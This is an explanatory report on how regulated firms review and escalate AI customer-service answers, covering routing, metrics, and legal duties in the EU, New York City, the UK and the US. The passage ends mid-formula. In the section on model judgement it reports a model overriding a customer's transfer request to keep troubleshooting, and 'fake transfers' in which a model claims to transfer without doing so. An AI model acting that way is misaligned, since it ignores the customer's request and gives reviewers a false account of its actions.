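# Human review procedures for AI answers in regulated customer service

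## What is human review of AI answers, and where does it happen?

Human review of AI answers means that people approve or correct what an AI system tells a firm's customers, or take over the conversation. Banks, insurers, energy suppliers and other regulated firms use these systems, usually built on large language models, to answer chat messages and phone calls. Staff handle the conversations that the system should not finish alone. An escalation passes a conversation or a drafted answer from the AI system to a person with authority to act on it. The handoff is the transfer itself, including the conversation record that the person receives.

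Routing logic and a written review procedure govern human review of AI answers. The routing logic is the set of rules, classifiers and model judgements that decide whether the system answers, asks a question or escalates, and to which team. The review procedure sets out which AI answers staff check, when, against what standard, and with what power to change them. Different teams may write the two, and a case that the procedure assigns to a person reaches that person only if the routing logic sends it there.

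### The path of one message

Suppose a customer types into her bank's app, "There's a £240 payment to a shop I've never heard of, and now my rent has bounced." She has already completed one journey step (a stage of her dealings with the firm) by logging in, so the software has identified her account. Stating the problem is the next step.

The system first has to work out what the customer wants and whether it may act on the request. *Route Before Response* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for financial institutions that splits this job in two. A language model reads the message and the earlier turns, then proposes one service and one object, such as an account. Ordinary program code then checks the proposal against fixed rules and the current state of the session, such as whether the customer has proved her identity. The code then dispatches the request to the service, asks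 a clarifying question, defers, hands off to a person, or rejects the request. In one example, changing a single permission from true to false changes the outcome from dispatch to rejection, even though the request and the object stay the same. The tests used 600 synthetic scenarios, so they show how the mechanism works but don't provide rates for live traffic.

If the request goes through, a second component looks up the facts and writes the reply. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million customers. Nubank's AI agents follow routines, which are staff instructions the company rewrote as ordered steps. If a card has not arrived, the agent fetches the tracking data, compares it with the expected dates, asks about the address and offers a replacement. It transfers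 the conversation to a person when the situation falls outside its routines, it cannot retrieve the data it needs, or its confidence in the proposed reply is low.

The £240 payment probably needs a question first, because the shop may trade under another name. At the British bank NatWest, Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Customers in Distress*, built an agent that asks targeted questions and sorts each case into fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive, so that the right specialist team receives it. A separate component looks for customers who show signs of vulnerability or want to leave the chat, and directs them elsewhere, such as to a specialist team's phone line.

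A trigger is a stated condition that should cause an escalation, such as a disputed payment or a request to speak to a person. The example message contains at least two triggers, the unknown payment and the bounced rent. A system could handle the unknown payment perfectly and do nothing about the bounced rent.

Firms also differ over what counts as an escalation. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into programs that check conversations, counts a live transfer, a ticket for a human specialist, a notice that a person will contact the customer, or a link that immediately opens a live chat with a person. It does not count a phone number, an email address or a general support page, because the customer still has to make contact. By that rule, NatWest's phone line is an escalation only if the bank connects the call. A bank that records "please ring us" as an escalation will report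 better figures than a stricter bank with identical conversations.

### Approval, takeover and checking

People can enter this path before the customer sees an answer, during the conversation, or after it has ended.

With approval before sending, a reviewer reads the draft and accepts or changes it. Only this arrangement can keep a wrong sentence from reaching the customer. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system at T-Tech in which software proposed each next action and staff approved the important ones, such as sending a message or closing the chat. Over one week, staff accepted 50.81% of the drafted messages and between 85% and 92% of the proposals to click a control, close a chat or transfer it.

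Annotators examined why staff had rejected proposals of all types and attributed 37.2% of the rejections to personal preference or optional steps, so a rejected draft was not necessarily mistaken. Approval also takes time. When T-Tech dropped the compulsory final confirmation, staff time per customer fell from 188 to 150 seconds, and blind assessors found no significant change in the correctness of case outcomes. That is a fair argument against requiring staff to approve everything, though an average over routine cases can hide a rare and serious error.

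Approval also doesn't ensure that the customer's problem gets handled, because the reviewer judges only the draft on the screen. A reviewer will approve a clear, accurate paragraph on how to dispute a payment, but the problem remains unresolved if neither the software nor the reviewer opens the dispute.

In a live takeover, the AI system talks to the customer until a person steps in. The person cannot unsend the system's earlier messages but can stop things from getting worse. The best evidence comes from an unregulated business, the Chinese shopping platform Taobao. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment there with 647 service workers. Workers supervised 11,069 AI-handled chats. Because nobody could watch every chat, a monitoring algorithm flagged those at risk, and workers could also step in on their own judgement. People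 took over about 65% of the chats.

The results depended on why and when the person arrived. Wang and colleagues compared each group with similar chats that people had handled from start to finish:

| Reason for takeover | Chats | Change in length | Change in repeat contact | Change in rating (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm found a problem beyond the AI system | 4,879 | +19.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
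| Algorithm found a frustrated customer | 954 | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

Workers who took over chats because the customer was frustrated tended to do so late, after the anger had built up, and they wrote less and offered fewer solutions. The comparison used matched chats, but the reasons for takeover weren't randomly assigned, so some of the gap may come from customers who were harder to help. Still, the pattern fits the worry that workers take over too late to repair much.

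Reviewing a finished conversation comes too late to prevent errors in it, but the firm can still reopen the case, correct the customer's record, or change the system. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from another T-Tech system, an agent that answers questions about a referral programme. Professional assessors read 674 of its answers, and the team turned the recurring faults into 14 yes-or-no tests, ten of which it used to retrain the model. Later, assessors found a critical error in 0.7% of 722 stretches of live conversation. This kind of review can also cover conversations that nobody watched and no trigger flagged, if the firm includes some in its sample. If it samples only escalated cases, it will miss conversations that should have been escalated but stayed with the AI system.

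### What regulation adds

A shop that mishandles a message loses money and goodwill. In a regulated firm, a message that includes a complaint, a disputed payment or a sign of financial hardship can also trigger legal duties and deadlines, however well the AI system answers it.

This makes recognition a separate task from giving a good answer. In *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) noted that financial firms are legally expected to identify accurately when a customer is raising a dispute, and warned that chatbots and heavily scripted staff may react only to particular words. It quoted a customer whom a chat agent had promised a dispute and a provisional credit within 48 hours. The next agent admitted that nobody had opened a dispute and made the same promise, but 48 hours later there was still no dispute on the account. It is unclear from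 the complaint whether the agents were software or people, though this made little difference to the customer. Each reply was specific and reassuring, so a reviewer who judged only the text might well have passed it.

Other complainants described what the CFPB calls "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats itself and offers no way to reach a person. One had a card payment due that day, could not reach anyone, and expected a late fee. These individual complaints, most of them about an older and simpler generation of chatbots, cannot show how common the problem is, but they do show how the harm arises when a customer faces a deadline and cannot get help.

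### Four kinds of escalation and four rates

A warranted escalation is a case that the law or the firm's written policy requires a person to handle, whether or not the system passed it on. A missed escalation is a warranted case that the system did not pass to a person. A late escalation is a warranted case that the system passed on only after the delay had harmed the customer or made the problem harder to repair. An unneeded escalation is one that neither law nor policy required.

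These definitions depend heavily on the written policy. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test built around a simulated bank, the policy requires the assistant to try to help first with anything it can handle, and permits a transfer once the customer has asked for a person four times. If a customer asks three times and gives up, that would count as a missed escalation at a bank that honours the first request, but not under this policy. A firm can therefore reduce its count of missed escalations by rewriting its policy, though the policy must still meet legal requirements.

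Unneeded escalations use up staff time that warranted cases need, and how often they happen depends on how customers talk. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tested assistants on simulated customers and found that they handed one persona to a human in 31.2% of conversations where a handoff was possible, compared with 3.8% for a neutral customer. Graders judged 152 of that persona's 179 handoffs to be the wrong outcome.

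A hypothetical bank has 100,000 customer conversations a month. Its AI system escalates 8,000 of them, of which 6,000 warranted escalation. The AI system handles the other 92,000. Some of those also warranted escalation, but the bank does not know the number, *M*.

| Invented bank, one month | Warranted | Not warranted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Escalated** | 6,000 | 2,000 (unneeded) | 8,000 |
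| **Left with the AI system** | *M* (missed) | 92,000 − *M* | 92,000 |
| **Total** | 6,000 + *M* | 94,000 − *M* | 100,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- Precision is the share of escalated cases that were warranted: 6,000 ÷ 8,000 = 75%.
- Recall is the share of warranted cases that the system escalated: 6,000 ÷ (6,000 + *M*).
- The miss rate is one minus recall: *M* ÷ (6,000 + *M*).
- The elusion rate is the share of conversations left with the AI system that should have been escalated: *M* ÷ 92,000.

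The bank can calculate precision from cases its staff have handled. The other three rates depend on *M*, which the bank can estimate only by examining conversations that nobody escalated.

The miss rate and the elusion rate are easy to confuse because they count the same failures against different totals. If *M* is 2,000, the elusion rate is 2.2%, which sounds tolerable, but the miss rate is 25%, meaning that a quarter of the customers who should have reached a person did not. The 0.7% critical-error rate in T-Tech's referral service has the same kind of denominator as an elusion rate, because the assessors divided by all the segments they reviewed. It would not be a miss rate even if every error had been a missed escalation.

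The table counts late escalations among the 6,000 without separating them, which raises recall. To identify them, a bank has to record when each handoff happened and what effect the delay had.

### Why a high containment rate proves little

The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without a person taking part, whether or not the problem was solved. If a person joins every conversation that the invented bank escalates, its containment rate is 92%. That figure stays the same whatever *M* turns out to be:

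| Missed cases (*M*) | Containment | Elusion rate | Miss rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 667 | 92% | 0.7% | 10% | 90% |
| 2,000 | 92% | 2.2% | 25% | 75% |
| 6,000 | 92% | 6.5% | 50% | 50% |

The top row is a useful reference point because Atreya and colleagues report precision and recall above 90% for handoffs at NatWest, though they measured this on prepared test phrases, not live customers. At the invented bank, recall of exactly 90% would still mean that 667 customers a month who should have been handed to a person were not.

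Containment can improve because the service has got worse. If the invented bank tightens its routing logic and 1,000 of the 6,000 cases that warrant escalation no longer reach a person, containment rises to 93% and missed escalations rise by 1,000.

Firms and vendors nonetheless quote containment as a sign of success. Cole (2026), in *Is Your AI Escalation Strategy Breaking Customer Trust?*, repeats a claim by Cisco that one company's AI agent contains 66% of calls, but gives no figure for how many of those callers got what they needed. Researchers tend to be more careful. Gupta and colleagues use a self-service rate that counts only needs the automated service resolved. They note that this rate usually trades off against satisfaction, because a firm can raise satisfaction by sending hard cases and frustrated customers to people. *From Transcripts to AI Agents* (2026) measures the share of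 calls that an assistant can handle alone, but scores correct transfers separately and treats them as successes.

Stoianov and colleagues also tracked repeat contact alongside automation. Their agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a person, up from 63.3% for the older bot, and 28.9% of contacts led to another within 48 hours, down from 34.1%. Some of those customers will have come back with a new question, but a repeat rate of that size makes it hard to assume that closing a conversation meant solving the customer's problem.

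A session can also count as a success when the customer gives up. The system that Borovkov and colleagues describe counts a session as automated if the customer stops replying and a time limit passes, and anything she writes afterwards opens a new session. If the customer with the £240 payment gave up on such a system, came back the next day and only then reached a person, the records would show one automated session and one prompt escalation.

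## When does the law require a person?

Whether a case warranted escalation depends partly on the law. Some legal duties begin when the customer asks for a person. Others begin when her message contains a complaint, a disputed payment or another matter the rules single out, even if she doesn't ask for a person. Others depend on the type of communication the firm sends. Most of these rules predate language models, and several require a result without specifying who or what must produce it.

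| What sets the duty off | Example | What the firm must do | Must a person act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's request | EU Directive 2023/2673 on financial services sold at a distance | Provide human intervention | Yes |
| The content of the message | UK complaint rules; US Regulation E on electronic payments | Recognise the complaint or disputed payment, investigate it and reply by a deadline | Not expressly |
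| The type of communication | Rule 2210 of FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms | Have a qualified supervisor approve some messages before use and review others later | Yes, but the supervisor need not talk to the customer |

Request and content duties apply however confident the AI system is in its answer. Nubank's agents transfer a conversation when their confidence is low, but that confidence concerns only whether the proposed reply is right. A customer who types "let me speak to someone" has made a request, and one who types "I never made this payment" has disputed a payment, even if the system could answer both messages well. A firm that escalates only on low confidence will therefore miss cases that warrant escalation, including some on the subjects its system handles best.

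Software can also fail to recognise the request or the dispute. A firm can set a confidence threshold for recognition too, but that threshold applies to what the customer said, not to the quality of the reply.

### The EU right to human intervention

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) contains the clearest right to deal with a person in EU law. It covers financial services that consumers buy at a distance, such as online or by phone. When a firm uses online tools, consumers may "request and obtain human intervention" before they enter the contract, and "in justified cases" afterwards. The firm must provide this intervention in the same language as its pre-contract information.

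This right is part of the Directive's rules on explaining a contract, so it has limited use in everyday customer service. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, its purpose is to help the consumer understand how the contract affects her finances. The Council of the EU (2023) refers to "fully automated tools" in a note on the negotiated compromise, so the legislators seem to have had chatbots and robo-advisers in mind, not employees who use software to draft replies.

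Legal commentaries differ on the right to human intervention after the customer has signed. Lexgo's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance* limits it to cases where human intervention is justifiable. CMS Law-Now's *EU publishes directive on distance financial services contracts in official journal* (2023) says firms are expected to make a person available during the contract and at renewal, without that condition. The directive's phrase "in justified cases" favours the narrower reading. Under that reading, someone choosing a loan only has to ask for a person, but an existing customer with a question about an unknown £240 payment would have to argue that her case is justified.

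The Directive also serves as a fallback. Lexgo notes that another EU law can apply in its place where that law governs a particular financial service. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 2* lists the Consumer Credit Directive as a second source of a right to human intervention. LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) reported that EU consumers had no general right covering all sectors to insist on a person when dealing with a chatbot. An energy supplier's customer, for example, cannot use the financial services rule, although national law may help her.

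EU countries had to write the Directive into national law by 19 December 2025 and apply it from 19 June 2026. Ireland missed both dates. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) reports that the finance minister signed the Irish regulations on 3 July 2026. The regulations add Part 5A to the Consumer Rights Act 2022, under which consumers can ask for a person instead of an AI chatbot when they buy financial products online or by phone, and in certain cases afterwards.

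The Irish regulations also prohibit deceptive or manipulative online interfaces. A trader who breaches this prohibition commits an offence and faces a fine or imprisonment. The Competition and Consumer Protection Commission or, where relevant, the Central Bank of Ireland prosecutes. Mason Hayes & Curran describe the offence as a breach of the interface rules, not of the right to a person. Still, a bank that made its "speak to someone" option hard to find might face questions under both.

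### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026 New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) proposed a broader rule. According to the National Law Review, the rule would cover traditional phone menus and rules-based chatbots as well as generative AI. It would apply to help with accounts, refunds, bills, complaints, cancellations, fraud claims and disputes. Businesses outside the city might also have to comply if they communicate with its residents.

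Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) sets out the three practices that the city would prohibit:

- failing to disclose promptly that the customer is dealing with an automated system;
- claiming to offer customer service while "repeatedly and unreasonably" sending customers to menus that don't address their question, or giving them "unresponsive, irrelevant, or erroneous information";
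- failing to provide either a single-step transfer to a person or, when nobody is available, instructions for getting a person's help.

A button, a voice command or a menu option would count as a single step. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los "bucles sin salida"* (2026) adds that customers would not have to go through more automated stages or explain why they want a person.

Press summaries make the duty sound narrower. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York* (Gold, 2026) describes a duty to connect people to a human agent if the chatbot cannot fulfil their request, but the prohibition that Legal 500 quotes contains no such condition. Under that wording, the firm would have to let a customer choose a human agent even if the chatbot was giving good answers. A policy like the one in τ-Knowledge's simulated bank, which permits a transfer after the fourth request, would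 be very hard to defend.

When no representative is available or the queue is unreasonably long, a business could give the customer its opening hours, a phone number, an email address, a form, a live chat or a way to leave a message with a reply deadline, instead of transferring the customer. A firm could therefore follow the city's rule by giving out a phone number, which SCOPE would not count as an escalation. Much will depend on how long a queue must be to count as unreasonable.

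If a business used an automated system without one of the specified routes to a person, the rule would create a rebuttable presumption of a deceptive and unconscionable trade practice. The city would not have to prove deception separately, and the business would have to produce evidence to rebut the presumption.

The record-keeping duties may matter more to anyone trying to count missed escalations. Businesses would have to keep machine-readable records for at least three years. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) lists logs of every covered interaction, the disclosures made at the start, annual totals, and evidence of the alternatives offered to customers who wanted a person. The logs would include conversations that stayed with the AI system, so a reviewer could search them for missed escalations, although those cases would not be marked.

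Infobae reports civil penalties of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for a third or later one within two years of an earlier penalty under the same provision, along with possible compensation for customers. Firms could face higher costs under the POWER Act, a separate bill the city is considering that would let consumers and some nonprofit groups sue. The National Law Review puts the bill's statutory penalties at up to $2,500 per violation and says a breach of the final chatbot rule could support such a lawsuit. If a court counted each customer as a violation, a firm that gave 100 customers no route to a person could owe up to $250,000.

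None of this is law yet. WilmerHale still described the rule as proposed on 26 November 2026. Accounts of the timetable conflict:

| Account | Public hearing | Deadline for comments |
|---|---|---|
| National Law Review | 19 November | 19 November |
| Infobae | 19 November | 18 December |
| Legal 500 | 18 December | 18 December |

La Nación's *Mamdani quiere obligar a las empresas a ofrecer atención humana* also gives 19 November for the hearing. WilmerHale was still encouraging companies to comment a week after that date, which fits the December deadline but does not establish when the hearing took place. The proposal has no effective date. The National Law Review said the department might act before the holiday shopping season, while La Nación predicted a transition period before any penalties.

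Sources also disagree about whether the rule would apply to national banks. Infobae, citing Bloomberg Law, reports that it would not cover companies under federal jurisdiction, including airlines and national banks. The National Law Review expects significant effects on banks, but says it is an open question whether federal law would preempt (override) the rule for national and state-chartered banks.

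An earlier New York City rule on subscriptions expressly exempts banks and credit unions, according to the National Law Review's *New York City Adopts Click-to-Cancel Subscription Rule* (2026). If the chatbot proposal had a similar exemption, lawyers would have little reason to debate preemption. The proposal's text most likely does not exclude national banks, but federal law may. A national bank would be unwise to treat that as settled.

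### Would access to a person help?

Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, doubts that access to a human representative would by itself solve customers' problems. According to the National Law Review, he asks what a representative can do if she is constrained by a script or lacks authority, and warns that firms may pass on the cost of compliance in higher prices.

The CFPB complaint, in which a second agent repeated the first one's empty promise, gives some support to his first point. So do the Taobao takeovers that did little for frustrated customers. Neither case tests a legal right to reach a person. New York's rule, as lawyers summarise it, would guarantee a representative without specifying what that representative must be able to do.

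Consumer advocates and former regulators reply that the rule protects people from systems that repeat themselves, give wrong information or obstruct refunds and disputes. They also want businesses to answer for the technology they use. Samuel Levine, who heads the DCWP, similarly told reporters that companies already hide behind technology to ignore complaints and avoid refunds, and that AI would make this worse (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*).

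That addresses a different problem from Levitin's. Access comes first, because a customer stuck in a loop cannot get help even from a well-trained employee with full authority. But access doesn't help if the employee can only repeat what the chatbot has already said. A firm can address this in its review procedure by specifying which staff may open a dispute, waive a fee or overturn a decision. The routing logic then has to send each case to someone with the right authority. The argument about prices is harder to assess, because neither side has estimated the cost.

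Steven Fulop, who leads the business group Partnership for New York City, objects that the standard is vague. According to Infobae's account of his interview with Bloomberg Law, he asked how anyone decides whether a chatbot has really solved a problem. He said companies would face more litigation without a precise definition.

He has a point about the parts of the proposal that judge service quality, such as the duty to help customers in a "reasonable and timely manner". T-Tech's records counted a session as automated when a customer had stopped replying, and a regulator could easily make the same mistake. His objection is much weaker against the single-step transfer, because an inspector can open the chat, press the button and see whether it leads to a person without judging the chatbot's answers. The city could narrow its quality standard and keep the right to reach a person.

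### Complaints and vulnerable customers in the UK

UK complaint rules largely avoid Fulop's difficulty because the duty is triggered by what the customer says, whether or not the reply solved the problem. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, defines a complaint as an expression of dissatisfaction about a financial service, justified or not, that alleges financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. The customer can complain orally or in writing and doesn't have to call it a complaint or ask for a person.

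A small change in a message can change the firm's duties. A customer who writes "There's a £240 payment to a shop I've never heard of" is asking the bank to look into a payment. If she adds "and your fraud checks did nothing, so now my rent has bounced", she has probably made a complaint as well. If so, the bank must acknowledge it promptly and investigate it competently, diligently and impartially. The bank has eight weeks to send a final response to most complaints, but only 15 business days for most complaints about payment services. It must also tell her that she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides disputes that firms and customers cannot settle themselves.

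The rules do not require a person to investigate each complaint, but the firm must make an individual responsible for overseeing how it handles complaints. A chatbot that can only describe the complaints process cannot investigate a complaint, so the complaint has to go to an employee or another program. That choice depends mainly on the firm's own policy, which then determines which complaints count as warranted escalations.

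The FCA's Consumer Duty, which took effect for most products in July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes giving them support that meets their needs without unreasonable barriers. The FCA regards a customer as vulnerable if her personal circumstances make her especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not take enough care. Its guidance groups the causes into poor health, life events such as bereavement, low resilience to shocks, and low capability, such as weak digital skills.

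A bounced rent payment, for instance, may indicate low financial resilience. The Duty gives customers no general right to demand a person. But if a customer cannot use the chatbot, or it does not recognise her situation, a firm that offers no other route will struggle to show that it supported her properly. The Financial Ombudsman Service has asked for clarity on how customers can reach a person. UK firms currently have to infer any requirement to offer one from a general duty, whereas New York proposes to require a button explicitly.

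New reporting rules make it more important for firms to recognise complaints. Under policy statement PS25/19, the FCA is replacing five complaints returns with one, and the first reporting period begins in January 2027. If a firm's chatbot treats expressions of dissatisfaction as ordinary questions, the firm will not report them as complaints, and it may appear to have happier customers than a competitor whose system recognises complaints correctly. Regulators who compare firms by their complaint numbers will need to allow for this.

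### Disputed payments in the United States

Regulation E, which protects US consumers who make electronic payments, sets a tighter timetable. A customer can report an error, such as an unauthorised payment, orally or in writing. She generally has until 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing the error. Her notice has to let the bank identify her and her account and, as far as possible, explain what she thinks went wrong, but it needs no special wording.

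The bank then has ten business days to investigate and decide. It can usually take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits her account within that time, and longer for some transactions, such as those at a shop's card terminal. It must correct an error within one business day of finding it and report the result within three business days of finishing the investigation.

A bank may require customers to report errors to a particular phone number or address, but it then needs reasonable procedures for referring customers who report them elsewhere. Its chatbot therefore has to recognise a disputed payment whether or not the bank accepts reports through the chat. If the bank does accept them, the report starts the ten days; otherwise the chatbot must direct the customer to the right number or address.

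Regulation E does not require a human investigator, and a bank could let software open the dispute and issue the provisional credit. But the regulation's deadlines give the bank an objective test for late escalation. If its policy sends disputes to staff and a case reaches them on the eleventh business day with no decision and no credit, the bank has already missed a legal deadline.

### FINRA's approval and supervision rules

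FINRA regulates the messages that brokerage firms send and how supervisors check them. Its Rule 2210 sorts written messages, including electronic ones, partly by audience size. A message that a firm makes available to more than 25 retail investors within any 30-day period is a retail communication, and one that goes to 25 or fewer is correspondence.

A registered principal, a supervisor who has passed a qualifying examination, must generally approve a retail communication before the firm uses it. Exceptions include messages that neither make a financial recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services. The firm can send correspondence before reviewing it. Rule 3110 then requires a review according to risk, under written procedures that must identify customer complaints and instructions, among other things. Merely opening a message does not count as reviewing it. The firm must record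 who reviewed a message, when, and what action followed any significant problem.

The audience and subject of a message determine whether a person approves it as a draft or checks it after the conversation is finished. FINRA stated in 2024 guidance that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system produced them. It added that a chatbot's messages may be correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their nature and how many people receive them.

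A fixed answer that promotes a fund and appears in 400 customers' chats in a month is a retail communication, so a principal has to approve it first. A fixed answer about resetting a password would normally fall under the exception. An answer that a model composes for one customer looks like correspondence. Classification is harder when a model gives 400 customers nearly the same promotional paragraph in slightly different words, because each message has one recipient but together they have the effect of an advertisement. Nobody could approve all 400 during live chats, so a cautious firm would have a principal approve the source material in advance, then restrict the model to that material and review a sample of its answers.

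None of this gives the customer a right to speak to a person. A brokerage firm could supervise its chatbot as FINRA requires and still leave customers with no way to reach one.

### Does the EU AI Act cover service chatbots?

The AI Act's human oversight duties will apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In financial services, these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or that assess risk or set prices in life and health insurance. A chatbot that explains a bill, takes a complaint or tracks a missing card is not listed as high-risk. If the same chat window also collects answers for a credit assessment, the assessment can be high-risk even though the rest of the conversation is not.

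Two related rights apply to decisions rather than conversations. Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems and significantly affect them, but an explanation is not the same as access to a person. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, goes further. Inside Privacy describes a right to human review of decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. This right may cover a system that refuses a loan on its own, but it will not cover one that explains how to apply for a loan.

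Service chatbots must meet the AI Act's disclosure rule, which requires people to know when they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* gives customer support assistants, complaints chatbots and fraud-reporting hotlines as examples. The rule does not apply if an employee writes to the customer using AI suggestions, provided the employee's involvement is meaningful, which means more than copying and pasting the suggestion. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines also cover a separate exception for text under human review, but it concerns text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so it would not normally apply to a private chat.

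Having staff approve answers before they are sent can therefore change a firm's legal position as well as the quality of its answers. T-Tech's staff rejected about half of the drafted messages, so they were exercising some judgement. If staff at a European bank with a similar arrangement approved every draft within a second or two, the bank would struggle to argue that its customers were dealing with a person.

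## How does an AI system decide to hand over to a person?

An AI system can escalate when a message matches a fixed rule, a trained classifier flags the conversation, a counter reaches its limit, or the language model judges that a person should take over. Many systems combine several of these mechanisms, and each tends to miss a different kind of case.

| Mechanism | What causes the handoff | A case it tends to miss |
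|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | A listed word, button press or account event | "Who are these people and why do they have my £240?", which contains neither "fraud" nor "dispute" |
| Trained classifier | A score above a set threshold | A type of case that is rare or mislabelled in the training examples |
| Counter | A set number of requests or failed attempts | A customer who gives up one request short of the limit |
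| The model's own judgement | The model's reading of the conversation and its instructions | A customer who asks for a person while the model still has steps to try |

### Fixed triggers

With a fixed trigger, the firm lists words or events, and ordinary code escalates when one occurs. The same message always produces the same result, the check takes almost no computation, and an auditor can read the list. But *SCOPE* notes that such patterns miss anything they do not literally contain. A longer list catches more wordings but also produces more false alarms, since "I don't dispute the charge" contains "dispute".

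A button avoids the problem of wording, but many customers don't press it. Yarullin (2025), in *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question*, reports that most escalations at Intercom, a customer service software company, now come from what customers write rather than from the "Talk to a person" button.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples which conversations need a person. It gives each conversation a score, and the firm chooses the score above which the system escalates. The classifier can recognise wording that nobody listed if it resembles wording in the training data. An early example, *Time to Transfer* (2020), scored each message using only the conversation up to that point, so it could recommend a handoff during the chat.

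Intercom's classifier decides whether the company's AI agent, Fin, answers the customer, offers to hand them over to a person, or hands them over immediately. It takes into account guidelines from the business using Fin, such as an instruction to hand over customers who are angry about billing. When a guideline leads to a handover, the classifier identifies which one, so staff can see why they received the case.

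Intercom first used a large language model to make these decisions. It then trained smaller models on 100,000 examples labelled with the large model's outputs, and finally built a different kind of classifier trained on 4 million examples. This classifier was 97.4% accurate on Intercom's evaluation set. It handles about 90% of cases, and a large language model handles the rest, mostly very long or complex conversations. In a live comparison, the new system resolved more conversations and detected escalations half a second faster. Yarullin adds that adjusting the thresholds reduced missed escalations, but doesn't say by how much.

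A classifier can be highly accurate and still miss many of the conversations that need a person, because most conversations don't need one. Suppose 8,000 of the invented bank's 100,000 monthly conversations warrant escalation. A classifier that never escalated anything would be 92% accurate. One with Intercom's accuracy of 97.4% would make 2,600 errors, and its recall could be anywhere from 67.5%, if all the errors were missed escalations, to 100%, if all were unneeded ones.

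A classifier trained on another model's decisions can also learn that model's mistakes, although Yarullin found that one of Intercom's classifiers often made better decisions than the model that labelled its examples. If the labelling model consistently misses some kind of vulnerable customer, the classifier has few correct examples of those customers to learn from.

Classifiers that look for frustration cannot detect it until the customer shows it. This may partly explain why workers at Taobao reached frustrated customers so late. Taobao also screened chats before they began. According to Wang and colleagues, fewer than 10% of chats, all about standardised issues, were eligible for the AI system. Customers with unusual problems could therefore reach a person without first trying and failing to get help from the AI system.

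### Counters

Some triggers depend on earlier events in the conversation, which the system tracks with a counter. For example, a firm may want to escalate after a customer's second request for a person, or after three unsuccessful clarifying questions.

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer service system at a financial platform that counts clarifying questions and requests for a person. On each turn, a language model assigns the conversation to one of seven subjects and signals whether the customer may need a person. Ordinary code updates the stored counts, then decides whether a handoff is appropriate. The model receives only a limited number of recent turns, so the counts also preserve requests that are no longer in its input.

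A counter's usefulness depends on its limit. Wu and colleagues neither publish nor test their limits, which they describe as "serving configuration, not experimental claims".

A counter can also miss repeated requests when it resets. The platform's system clears its stored state when the subject changes, so that details from one problem don't affect another. Suppose a customer asks to speak to a person about the £240 payment, then asks to speak to one about her bounced rent. If the software treats these as different subjects, it may count her second request as her first. A firm could prevent this by resetting the count of clarifying questions but keeping the count of requests for a person.

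After launch, reviewers judged 89.52% of 1,508 sessions correct, compared with 79.00% of 1,508 sessions on the older system. The sessions came from different entry points and the team did not assign customers at random, so differences between the customers may explain some of the gap. The figures are also weak evidence about handoffs, and the team had not yet fully labelled its test data for whether the system chose the right action, such as answering, asking or escalating.

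Code can count repeated requests, but deciding whether two messages make the same request takes judgement. *SCOPE* tested this on 286 conversations, using a policy that called for escalation once a customer had raised the same unresolved request three times. Each model had to judge whether the agent had escalated exactly when it should. GPT-5.5 was right 89% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78%. The much smaller GPT-5.4-nano was right 56% of the time, little better than guessing because the two possible answers were almost equally common. When *SCOPE* split the judgement into smaller questions and combined the answers in code, the small model's score rose to 82%.

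That policy can also disadvantage helpful customers. A message doesn't count as a repeat if it adds information that changes the situation, so a customer who supplies a relevant new fact each time may never reach three repeats.

### The model's own judgement

The most flexible arrangement gives the language model a transfer tool and written instructions, and lets it decide when to use the tool. The model can respond to situations that nobody anticipated, but it can also recognise a trigger for handover and continue without transferring the customer.

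*XYEval* (2026) reproduces a simulated telecoms conversation in which a customer whose picture messages weren't working said that a human agent would solve the problem. The model noted in its reasoning that she was demanding a transfer, then listed the remaining diagnostic steps and asked her to work through them. She did, but nothing improved, and she got her transfer only after asking again. The model behaved correctly if the firm's policy puts troubleshooting first, but if the policy requires a transfer at the first request, the model recognised the trigger and overrode it.

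A model can also tell a customer that it is transferring her without ever calling the transfer tool, which the grading instructions in *MemComposer* (2026) call a "fake transfer." The customer is left waiting for a person who isn't coming, and a reviewer who reads only the messages sees nothing wrong. A firm can find these cases by comparing transfer announcements with the record of tool calls, and prevent them by having code send the announcement only after the transfer succeeds.

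### The cost threshold

A system that escalates on low confidence needs a rule for when confidence is too low to answer. The usual rule compares the expected cost of answering with the cost of a person's time.

Suppose a wrong answer costs £200 on average and a person's time costs £5. If the chance of error is *e*, answering costs *e* × £200 on average. Escalating is cheaper when:
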